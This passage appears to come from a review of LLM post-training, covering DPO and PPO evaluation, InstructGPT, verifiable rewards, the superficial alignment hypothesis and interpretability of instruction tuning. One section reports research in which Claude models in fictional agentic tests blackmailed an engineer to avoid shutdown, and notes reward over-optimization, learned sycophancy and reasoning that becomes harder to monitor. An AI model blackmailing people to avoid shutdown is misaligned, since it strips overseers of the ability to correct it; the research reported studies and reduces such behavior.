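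The researchers also compared GPT-4's judgments with people's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When GPT-4 was asked only which summary was better, it chose DPO's 47% of the time, which would have reversed the result. It favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. Asking it to consider conciseness as well raised DPO's share to 54%. Yet GPT-4 had agreed with individual human choices slightly more often when asked the simpler question, 70% of the time against 67%. A judge can therefore agree with people on most pairs and still rank two systems incorrectly if its errors tend to favor one of them.

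DPO became the main method for open models in 2024. Lambert, who used it for several of them, estimates that it gives about 80% or more of the final performance at much lower cost.

### What the training did for GPT-3

InstructGPT is the classic example of the whole procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test that included identifying harmful outputs. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. The contractors wrote the first prompts themselves, because customers of the original GPT-3 rarely submitted plain instructions.

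| Step | Prompts | What contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | about 13,000 | Written answers |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | Rankings of answers |
| PPO | about 31,000 | Nothing |

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Even during instruction tuning, a model could get worse at predicting reference answers while writing answers people liked more. The loss on unseen answers began to worsen after one pass through the data, but they continued for 16 passes because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving.

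Contractors preferred the outputs of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Instruction tuning accounted for part of this gain. It improved GPT-3 more than a good few-shot prompt did, and PPO gave the best results. The final instruction-tuning and PPO runs for the largest model together took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

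The test prompts may have favored InstructGPT because they came from the same source as the training prompts, though from different customers. The researchers therefore repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were similar.

InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41% of the time) when it had to work from a supplied text, as in summarization. When the prompt asked for respectful output, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3, but without that request it did no better. When researchers explicitly asked for toxic output, InstructGPT was far more toxic than GPT-3. It had become better at following instructions, including bad ones. OpenAI had told contractors to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

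### Academic tasks, new raters and unfamiliar requests

The InstructGPT team also compared their data with the academic collections behind FLAN and T0. They trained two copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, each on about a million examples from one of the collections. Both did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt, but worse than GPT-3 instruction-tuned on the contractors' 13,000 prompts. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

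Classification and question answering, the staples of academic datasets, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison therefore reflects how well the training data matched customers' use more than it reflects the merits of instruction tuning as a method. The ranking might well have been different on a test of classification tasks.

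OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of the 40 people who supplied its training data. The company hired more contractors, who had supplied no training data and hadn't taken the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of people in the group left out 69.6% of the time.

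The small drop suggests that the reward models had learned preferences the contractors largely shared. But the new contractors came from the same companies as the original group, which consisted mostly of English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. The experiment doesn't show how well the preferences of, say, doctors or Brazilian teenagers would match theirs.

InstructGPT also followed kinds of instructions that were rare in its training data, which was more than 96% English. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments in French, the same kind of failure as with the moon landing. Another prompt asked what a list did in a piece of code. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list in prose, though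 not quite correctly.

These examples are suggestive, but Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to illustrate the point and didn't measure how often the behavior occurred. GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, so the knowledge was often already in the model. InstructGPT frequently replied in English to instructions in other languages.

Some of InstructGPT's mistakes probably came from the preferences themselves. When a user asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT said the outcome couldn't be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspected that the contractors had rewarded hedging in general and that the reward model had learned to do the same. A model can learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in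 the same way. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. The researchers attributed this mistake to a lack of training prompts with false premises.

### The alignment tax

PPO lowered the model's scores on SQuAD and DROP, two tests of reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call the loss of capability from making a model behave as people want an "alignment tax". They worried that a large loss would encourage developers to use models that behave less well.

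Their remedy was to keep some pretraining going during PPO. For each update, they added a term that rewards the model for predicting ordinary text from the pretraining data:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The coefficient γ sets how much this term counts. OpenAI called the method PPO-ptx and used it for the models it named InstructGPT. The method reduced the drops in performance on all the affected datasets. The model did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on DROP, one version of SQuAD and translation. Contractors liked the answers about as much as before.

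Strengthening the penalty for leaving the reference model worked less well. Raising β sharply reduced the reward and never fully restored performance on the two reading tests. This may be partly because the penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, so it has little direct influence on translation if few customers ask for translations.

### Rewards that a program can check

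InstructGPT did badly when an instruction contained several explicit conditions, such as a request for ten movies made in the 1930s and set in France. It also had trouble writing a summary in a set number of sentences. Human comparisons are a poor way to teach a model to meet such conditions, because a rater may not count the sentences and a reward model has to infer from examples whether the count matters.

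Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The check can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, run tests on code, or use a short script to count sentences and commas for an instruction such as "use exactly three sentences and no commas". The answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 introduced the name RLVR in 2024 and DeepSeek R1 made the method popular in 2025. Tülu 3 used about a million examples for instruction tuning and another million for preference training, but only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR.

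Suppose the reference model meets both conditions one time in ten. Passing and failing answers then have the same probabilities and rewards as the two answers in the earlier example, so at β = 0.1 the model that maximizes the penalized objective passes almost every time. But all passing answers have the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, even when an answer in three sentences without commas is false or pointless. Because the script checks only these two conditions, other qualities of a good answer have to come from the earlier stages or from another reward.

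Checkable rewards have worked very well for reasoning. Olmo 3.1's developers used them to train a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and Lambert reports that performance was still rising when they had to stop.

Results are more mixed for precise instructions. All of Olmo 3 Instruct's training after the supervised stage raised its IFEval score by only about four points. Models that reason well don't automatically follow instructions well either. OpenThinker3, for example, excelled at mathematics but not at following instructions.

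A high IFEval score can also overstate how well a model follows instructions. The benchmark uses a limited set of constraint types, such as length limits and required keywords, and developers can train on the same types. A model may learn to follow those without learning to follow unfamiliar ones. IFBench therefore tests other kinds of constraint. Lambert identifies the main challenge for RLVR as generalization to other tasks, and for RLHF as over-optimization, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward model.

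### How far trained behavior carries

The same problem arises when developers train a model to behave ethically. Anthropic had used mostly chat data to train its Claude 4 models to do this. In fictional tests where the models could act on their own through software tools, they sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this happened mainly because the training covered conversations well but not independent work, where the models fell back on patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

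The researchers first tried training on situations very similar to the tests. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to do the wrong thing. Its average rate of misbehavior across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even less well. The researchers suspected that this model was poor at judging conduct in such settings. Preference-trained judges may therefore be unreliable on material unlike their training data.

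Examples that included careful reasoning about why the bad option was wrong helped much more, reducing the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%. A very different dataset achieved the same result with about 1/28 as much text. It consisted of conversations in which a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the assistant had no tools and no decision of its own to make. The model trained on this dataset also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behavior than the models trained on imitations of the tests.

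The quality of the answers mattered more than whether the setting was unfamiliar. To make the advice dataset, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, close to its starting level.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text that contained no conversations. Documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well together lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

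In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found related evidence that earlier training affects what a model learns from later examples. They trained models on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave them identical alignment training, and the models could still end up with different values. The same good answers are apparently compatible with several underlying rules, and the earlier documents help determine which one the model learns.

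Some training fixes still work well outside the conditions they were developed in. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents knew what to look for and could measure their progress.

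Developers can't count on that for problems nobody has described yet. Anthropic applied the lessons from *Teaching Claude Why* to its models from Claude Opus 4.5 onward, and Opus 4.5 showed no misbehavior on the original tests. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) still wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Poor generalization is also getting harder to detect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text may reveal less about why it behaved well in a test.

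## How much instruction following the pretrained model already has

Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT changed the model a lot but took very little computation compared with pretraining. One possible explanation is that pretraining had already taught the model nearly everything it needed. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*.

The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining. Alignment, the paper's term for post-training, teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The web contains jokes, quarrels, worksheets and helpful explanations, and a base model can continue any of them. On this view, post-training makes the model produce the helpful explanation, and a small number of examples should be enough.

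### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested this by tuning LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. They took 400 highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They kept the style of the answers uniform and varied the prompts as much as they could.

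People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and Text-Davinci-003's in 65%. They preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's in the remaining 57% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of Alpaca with the same base model and 52 times as many training examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and rated 25 as excellent and 6 as failures.

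The test may have favored LIMA somewhat, because the researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts as well as part of the training data. Different groups did the two jobs, but the researchers admit to "significant contact" between them. A bigger limitation is that the raters chose the answer they preferred, and studies of models that imitated ChatGPT found that people often like a fluent answer without noticing its mistakes. LIMA is therefore strong evidence that a thousand examples can teach a model to answer like an assistant, but weaker evidence about the model's capabilities.

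### A prompt in place of training

If post-training mostly selects a format, an assistant and its base model should agree on most tokens. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the assistant Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely next token. At every position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the assistant chose.

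The token the assistant chose was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. Where the models disagreed, the assistant's token was usually a word expressing style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" or "cannot". The differences were largest at the start of an answer. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices already included the name "Chihuahua".

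This method makes the base model look more capable than it is on its own, because at each position it continues a good beginning that the assistant wrote. A few differences can also matter a great deal. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, note that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but that working out which of the remaining moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

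Lin and colleagues next tried to get the same behavior from base models with a prompt alone. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful, honest assistant and gives three example requests with answers. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it fits and a closing summary. One request is for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers comfort and better suggestions.

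GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and engagement, and ChatGPT scored their safety. The average scores were:

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Tuned assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With ordinary examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18, so most of the improvement came from the style of URIAL's answers and the description of the assistant. Tuning also made some answers worse. The tuned Mistral model answered that Facebook's parent company had not changed its name, while the base model with URIAL correctly gave the new name.

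The scores do little to separate good models. GPT-4's own answers scored 4.80, only 0.06 more than those of the prompted 70-billion-parameter base model, although the open models were clearly weaker at coding and mathematics. Lin and colleagues say that even with their prompt, tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

### Training on answers alone

Instruction tuning shows a model what good answers look like and which answer goes with which instruction. Hewitt and colleagues removed the pairing by replacing every instruction in LIMA's training data with an empty string and training models on the answers alone. This makes assistant-like text more likely in general, without teaching the model to connect an answer to a request.

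They also tried ordinary instruction tuning on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title. An LLM judge compared each model's answers to general requests with those of the same base model tuned on LIMA's full data. The method corrects for answer length, and a win rate of 50% would mean the two models were equally good.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
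| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models trained only on answers nearly matched models trained on both instructions and answers. Restatements of the question at the start of answers don't explain this result. Fewer than 10% of answers begin that way, and after the researchers removed most of the restatements, the OLMo model trained only on answers still won 43.3% of its comparisons with the one trained on both.

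In a further test that helps explain the result, the researchers compared the probability a model gave to an instruction's own answer with the probability it gave to an answer to a different instruction. The base version of Llama 2 gave the instruction's own answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% for the base version and 74.3% for the tuned one. The base models could already match answers to instructions about as well as the tuned models.

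Base models still fail to answer because some other text is more likely than both the relevant answer and the irrelevant one. After a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model may give the recipe a higher probability than a cover letter, but give a request for a cake recipe a higher probability than both. Training on answers raises the probability of recipes and cover letters alike, and the model then responds with the recipe because it was already the more likely of the two. The test only shows that a model gives a relevant answer a higher probability than an irrelevant one, whereas a judge usually has to choose between two relevant answers.

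Surprisingly, the models tuned on a single task could also follow instructions for other tasks. When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems answered in prose. The one trained on mathematics often ended its answers with four hash marks and a number, as its training examples did. The models trained on chess were the exception and answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because so many games open with the same few moves.

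They even got some instruction following without any further training, by adjusting Llama 2's token probabilities with three handwritten rules. One rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, another penalizes tokens already used, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 words. Together, the rules raised the base model's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%, and dropping any one lowered it to between 10% and 16%. The model still lost most comparisons, and the researchers thought only one of the three answers they printed was really good.

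In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) used about 123,000 training examples and misspelled, shuffled, deleted or replaced words, usually about a quarter of them, in the instructions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.3% on grade-school mathematics before this training and 58.4% after it, whether the instructions were clean or damaged. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it scored 65.8% before training, 65.8% after training on clean instructions and 66.0% after training on damaged ones. Because training changed the scores so little, these benchmarks could hardly show whether the wording mattered.

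### What more examples add

The hypothesis implies that a few examples should bring a model close to its best performance. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, checked this on tasks with objective scores: mathematics, coding, following precise instructions, and questions that take several steps to answer. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D as a power law:

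$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.78, taking a model from 20% to about 36%, and another tenfold increase would take it to about 63%. The pattern has to break down before accuracy reaches 100%, but the researchers found no sign that performance had leveled off after the first few hundred examples.

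They also had GPT-4o sort the Llama 3 models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more training. The superficial alignment hypothesis therefore fits the formatting results well, but much of the improvement on these tasks came from better reasoning.

Another experiment compared two copies of Llama 3 8B, one tuned on LIMA's data and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using the judge prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and almost never preferred the mathematics copy's. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o did favor the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%. Results that depend on an LLM judge, including those for URIAL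 and for training on answers alone, may therefore not reflect large differences in accuracy.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a score for every possible next token. The researchers trained only the final layer of a base model to reproduce the token probabilities of the assistant made from it. This could change which words the model chose, but not how the earlier layers processed the text.

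For Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, this was enough to eliminate the harmful and toxic responses in the tests, as full post-training had. On average, it recovered 78% of the assistant's gain on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, but only 58% of the gain in mathematics.

One problem was to find the total cost of some pastries. The modified model laid out the calculation neatly and got every subtotal right, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The assistant got the correct total, $694. Where the assistant wrote the 6, the base model's most likely token was 8. A count of differing tokens would include this error as one difference, the same as a missing "However".

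URIAL and tuning on LIMA's data look worse on the same tests. URIAL raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's mathematics score only from 3.7% to 4.9%, compared with 23.0% for the assistant. Tuning on LIMA's data raised the base model's score to 5.8%, but also raised the rate of harmful responses from 66% to 84%.

### Can tuned models do anything new?

Higher scores do not show that tuned models can solve tasks their base models could not. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, looked for such tasks. They tuned 90 models in the style of FLAN, starting from Llama 2 and Mistral models of up to 13 billion parameters. They tested the tuned models without examples in the prompt and compared them with base models given a few worked examples.

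Tasks that were hard for the base models tended to be hard for the tuned models too, and the correlation was statistically significant. This is only modest evidence, because some tasks are harder than others for any model. Stronger evidence comes from six BIG-bench tasks that were unlike anything in the tuning data. The tuned models did better than guessing only on those where the base models given examples also did. The tuned models did best on tasks similar to the ones they had trained on.

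Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limits what an instruction-tuned model can do. Their experiments support this for fairly small models tuned on academic tasks with mostly short answers. They did not test long reasoning traces or reinforcement learning, which produced the largest later gains in mathematics.

### The shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame much of the dispute on vague terms and propose a definition that can be measured. They start from the length of the shortest computer program P that reaches a score of at least δ on a task T:

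$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of grade-school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. The program can be much shorter if it may use a pretrained model with parameters θ:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

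The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks have a large first number and a small second number. The definition sets no cutoff for "small", so the researchers report how performance rises with program length.

Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly. The researchers built many programs and recorded the best score they found at each length, so they may have missed shorter ones. Some programs add a prompt with examples, some contain training examples and tune the model on them, and others contain a small set of extra parameters. The researchers compress any text with the model itself, so predictable text takes fewer bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three.

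They tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and versions of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion, and found that some very short programs worked well. Without adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. One of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a single image, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Another program of about 500 bytes raised the smaller Olmo 3's score for translation into French from 22.6 to 34.4. Instruction following needed longer programs, and the best scores on IFEval required a little over a megabyte.

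Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared checkpoints from before and after post-training. The smaller Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to get its best mathematics score. After post-training, making the program longer than about one kilobyte barely changed the score. In their account, pretraining makes good performance possible, and post-training makes it far easier to reach. The choice of tests may explain part of this effect, because the developers of both models had included training data for these two benchmarks in post-training.

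SmolLM3 fits the hypothesis less well. Its base model reached only 58.4% in mathematics, and its score kept rising until the program had grown to 6.2 gigabytes, about the space needed to store all 3 billion of the model's parameters. After post-training, the model reached 82.8%, higher than the base model scored with any program.

The definition also doesn't count the work of finding a program. The researchers had 395,000 mathematics examples, but if they used them to train a small set of extra parameters, only those parameters counted toward the program's length. A short program therefore shows that the model needed little added information, though finding that information may have taken a lot of data and computation.

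### Facts and definitions

Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", while Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret their own results as support for it. Yet their measurements are largely compatible. Both groups found that a small adaptation can improve performance a lot, and that the best performance may require a much larger one.

The two groups disagree mainly about what it means for a model to have a capability. Raghavendra and colleagues take the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should be enough for a model to reach its full performance, so they count later gains in reasoning as new. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tie the claim to a chosen level of performance. They treat a short program that reaches 72% as evidence that pretraining supplied most of what that level requires, even if reaching 95% would take a far longer program.

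The word "superficial" causes a similar problem. Chen and colleagues use it for whatever the final layer can learn, so by their definition the pastry mistake is evidence of something deeper. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit the word to the final layer. When they trained only the final layer of Olmo 3, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate, while short programs produced in other ways did much better. Both findings can be true, since some changes need little information but have to be made in earlier layers.

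Whether knowledge comes from pretraining is easier to settle when "knowledge" means facts. If a model's pretraining data ended in March 2023, no prompt can get it to reliably name the most-streamed song of that year unless the prompt contains the answer. Raghavendra and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could learn such facts after pretraining, and that it used them better in multi-step questions if it had first trained on multi-step reasoning. This rules out the claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining, but is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' claim that it comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

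Whether post-training ever gives a model a new ability is an empirical question. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that post-training can make behavior the model can already reach more likely or expand the set of behaviors it can reach, and that the training method doesn't determine which happens. Supervised training on very good answers may teach a model behavior it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for moving away from the reference model may only amplify behavior the model already had. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found no new abilities in their instruction-tuned models. The jump in SmolLM3's mathematics score could reflect a new ability, or the researchers may have missed a better program.

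### Instructions in the pretraining data

These comparisons all assume that the base model has had no instruction tuning. This was reasonable for GPT-3 but is often wrong for recent models.

Developers now commonly finish pretraining with midtraining, a stage that uses a smaller set of higher-quality text. *Olmo 3* lists the full midtraining mixture for its base models, which totals about 100 billion tokens. The mixture includes 5.0 billion tokens from FLAN, 1.1 billion from the instruction-tuning data for Tülu 3, and about 8.3 billion from reasoning traces, many of them written by other companies' models. Together these sources make up about 14% of the mixture. The Tülu 3 portion alone is almost 1,500 times as large as LIMA's entire dataset.

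The developers included the instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. They also trained a version without them on the same number of tokens. Including them raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Anyone who compares the finished base model with the assistant therefore counts some of the effects of instruction data as effects of pretraining.

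Like Olmo 3, OLMo 2 was trained on instruction data before instruction tuning. Its midtraining data contained 17.0 billion tokens from FLAN, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). *FineInstructions* (2026) turns ordinary pretraining documents into pairs of instructions and answers, about three per document, producing datasets of up to 300 billion tokens.

A base model can train on such data and still be unable to use a chat template. The Olmo 3 developers tried keeping the special tokens that mark each message, but the base model then produced those tokens in its answers to test questions. Its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 49.4% to zero, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. The developers therefore removed the tokens and separated messages with blank lines. A base model that produces gibberish when given chat markers may still have trained on more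 than a million conversations formatted without them.

The problem affects the earlier studies to different degrees. Lin and colleagues state that their Llama 2 and Mistral base models had no instruction tuning, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can be sure of this for Llama 2. They therefore repeated their experiments on a February 2024 version of OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included any instruction data. That model reached a win rate of 43.7% after training on answers alone, which is some of the cleanest evidence that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to connect requests with answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran most of their experiments on checkpoints saved before midtraining, which avoids the largest known sources of instruction data.

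Ordinary web text includes many requests followed by good answers. Zhou and colleagues took three-quarters of LIMA's examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and a base model may well have learned what an answer to a question looks like from pages like these.

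## What post-training changes inside the model and in its probabilities

Post-training changes a model's behavior a great deal but its weights very little. *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version differ by less than 2% on average. Some researchers have looked inside base and instruction-tuned models to see what such small changes do. Others have measured how post-training affects output probabilities, which people often read as a judge's confidence.

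### How researchers look inside

At each token, a model's layers compute a list of numbers called the hidden state. The layers contain attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

To find the attention heads that matter for a behavior, researchers can estimate how much a small change in each head's output would shift the model's answer. This method is quick but approximate. Researchers get better evidence from a causal intervention, in which they switch a head off or replace its output with an average, then check whether the answer changes.

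Researchers also use probes, which are small separate classifiers trained to predict something, such as the correct answer, from the model's hidden state. If a probe succeeds, the hidden state contains that information, but the model may not be using it.

### Old heads with new strengths

Xuansheng Wu and colleagues made an early comparison of models before and after instruction tuning in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (2024). According to Ren and Wang's summary in *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), instruction tuning adjusted attention heads to capture relationships relevant to the instruction and shifted representations elsewhere in the layers toward the tasks users request. These changes were concentrated in the lower and middle layers.

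In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) asked whether tuning creates new mechanisms or adjusts existing ones. They used prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The model can continue with the sport in the prompt or with the correct one. Earlier work had found that some attention heads make the prompt's answer more likely, while others make the answer from the model's stored knowledge more likely.

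Each base model and its tuned version received exactly the same text, without a chat template. The researchers also tried a longer version that backed up the false claim with invented details, such as Messi's career in the NBA. The models repeated the false claim this often:

| Model | Short claim, base | Short claim, tuned | Detailed claim, base | Detailed claim, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
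| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made the model accept the short claim less readily and made little difference with the detailed one. One might expect training to follow instructions to make a model accept more of what the prompt claims.

The heads themselves mostly stayed the same. With the short claim, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads in each base model were also among the top ten in its tuned version. Only two or three heads per family switched between favoring the prompt and favoring stored knowledge. Suppressing five of the heads that favor the prompt reduced how often the base Gemma model repeated the false claim by 83 percentage points. In the tuned version, the rate fell by 34 points, from 36.9% to about 3%. Suppressing five random heads from the same part of the network had almost no effect.

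Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the strength of existing heads rather than replacing them. This fits Llama best, since the most important connections between components overlapped less in the other two families, especially in Qwen. The models were also small, and most of the questions were about athletes and their sports. A model acting as a judge faces a similar conflict when an answer contradicts what it has learned. Tuning may help it reject an error presented without evidence, but these results give little reason to expect the same when the answer includes invented evidence for the error.

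Ren and Wang found a larger change on another task. They had 15 models classify words as living or nonliving, and repeated each word after 1 to 15 other words. In base models, repetition made the correct answer more likely by about the same amount regardless of how many words intervened. In most tuned models, the benefit faded with distance, and in two of them repetition eventually made the correct answer less likely. Switching off the attention heads that retrieve earlier occurrences of a word sharply reduced the benefit of repetition only in base models. How much a tuned model still relies on the base model's mechanisms therefore seems to depend on the task.

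### Changes from one stage to the next

A comparison of a base model with a finished assistant combines the effects of every training stage. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured each stage of Tülu 3.1 8B separately. They collected the hidden states for many different texts and calculated how many directions these states varied in. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation along direction i, the effective number of directions is

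$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If four directions each account for a quarter of the variation, the effective rank is 4. If one accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

The effective rank of the model's representations rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. On a set of contest mathematics problems, the RLVR model did better than the DPO checkpoint when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when each had 256. RLVR apparently made the model produce common solutions more reliably and rare ones less often. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational", so the fall in effective rank may not have caused this change.

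Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested a simpler ability at each training stage of OLMo 2 7B. Their prompts listed pairs of words, added some distracting text and then asked for the partner of one word. The base model failed on 194 of 400 prompts, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. A probe's accuracy at reading the correct word from the hidden state rose from 78.7% to 95.3% after SFT and then leveled off.

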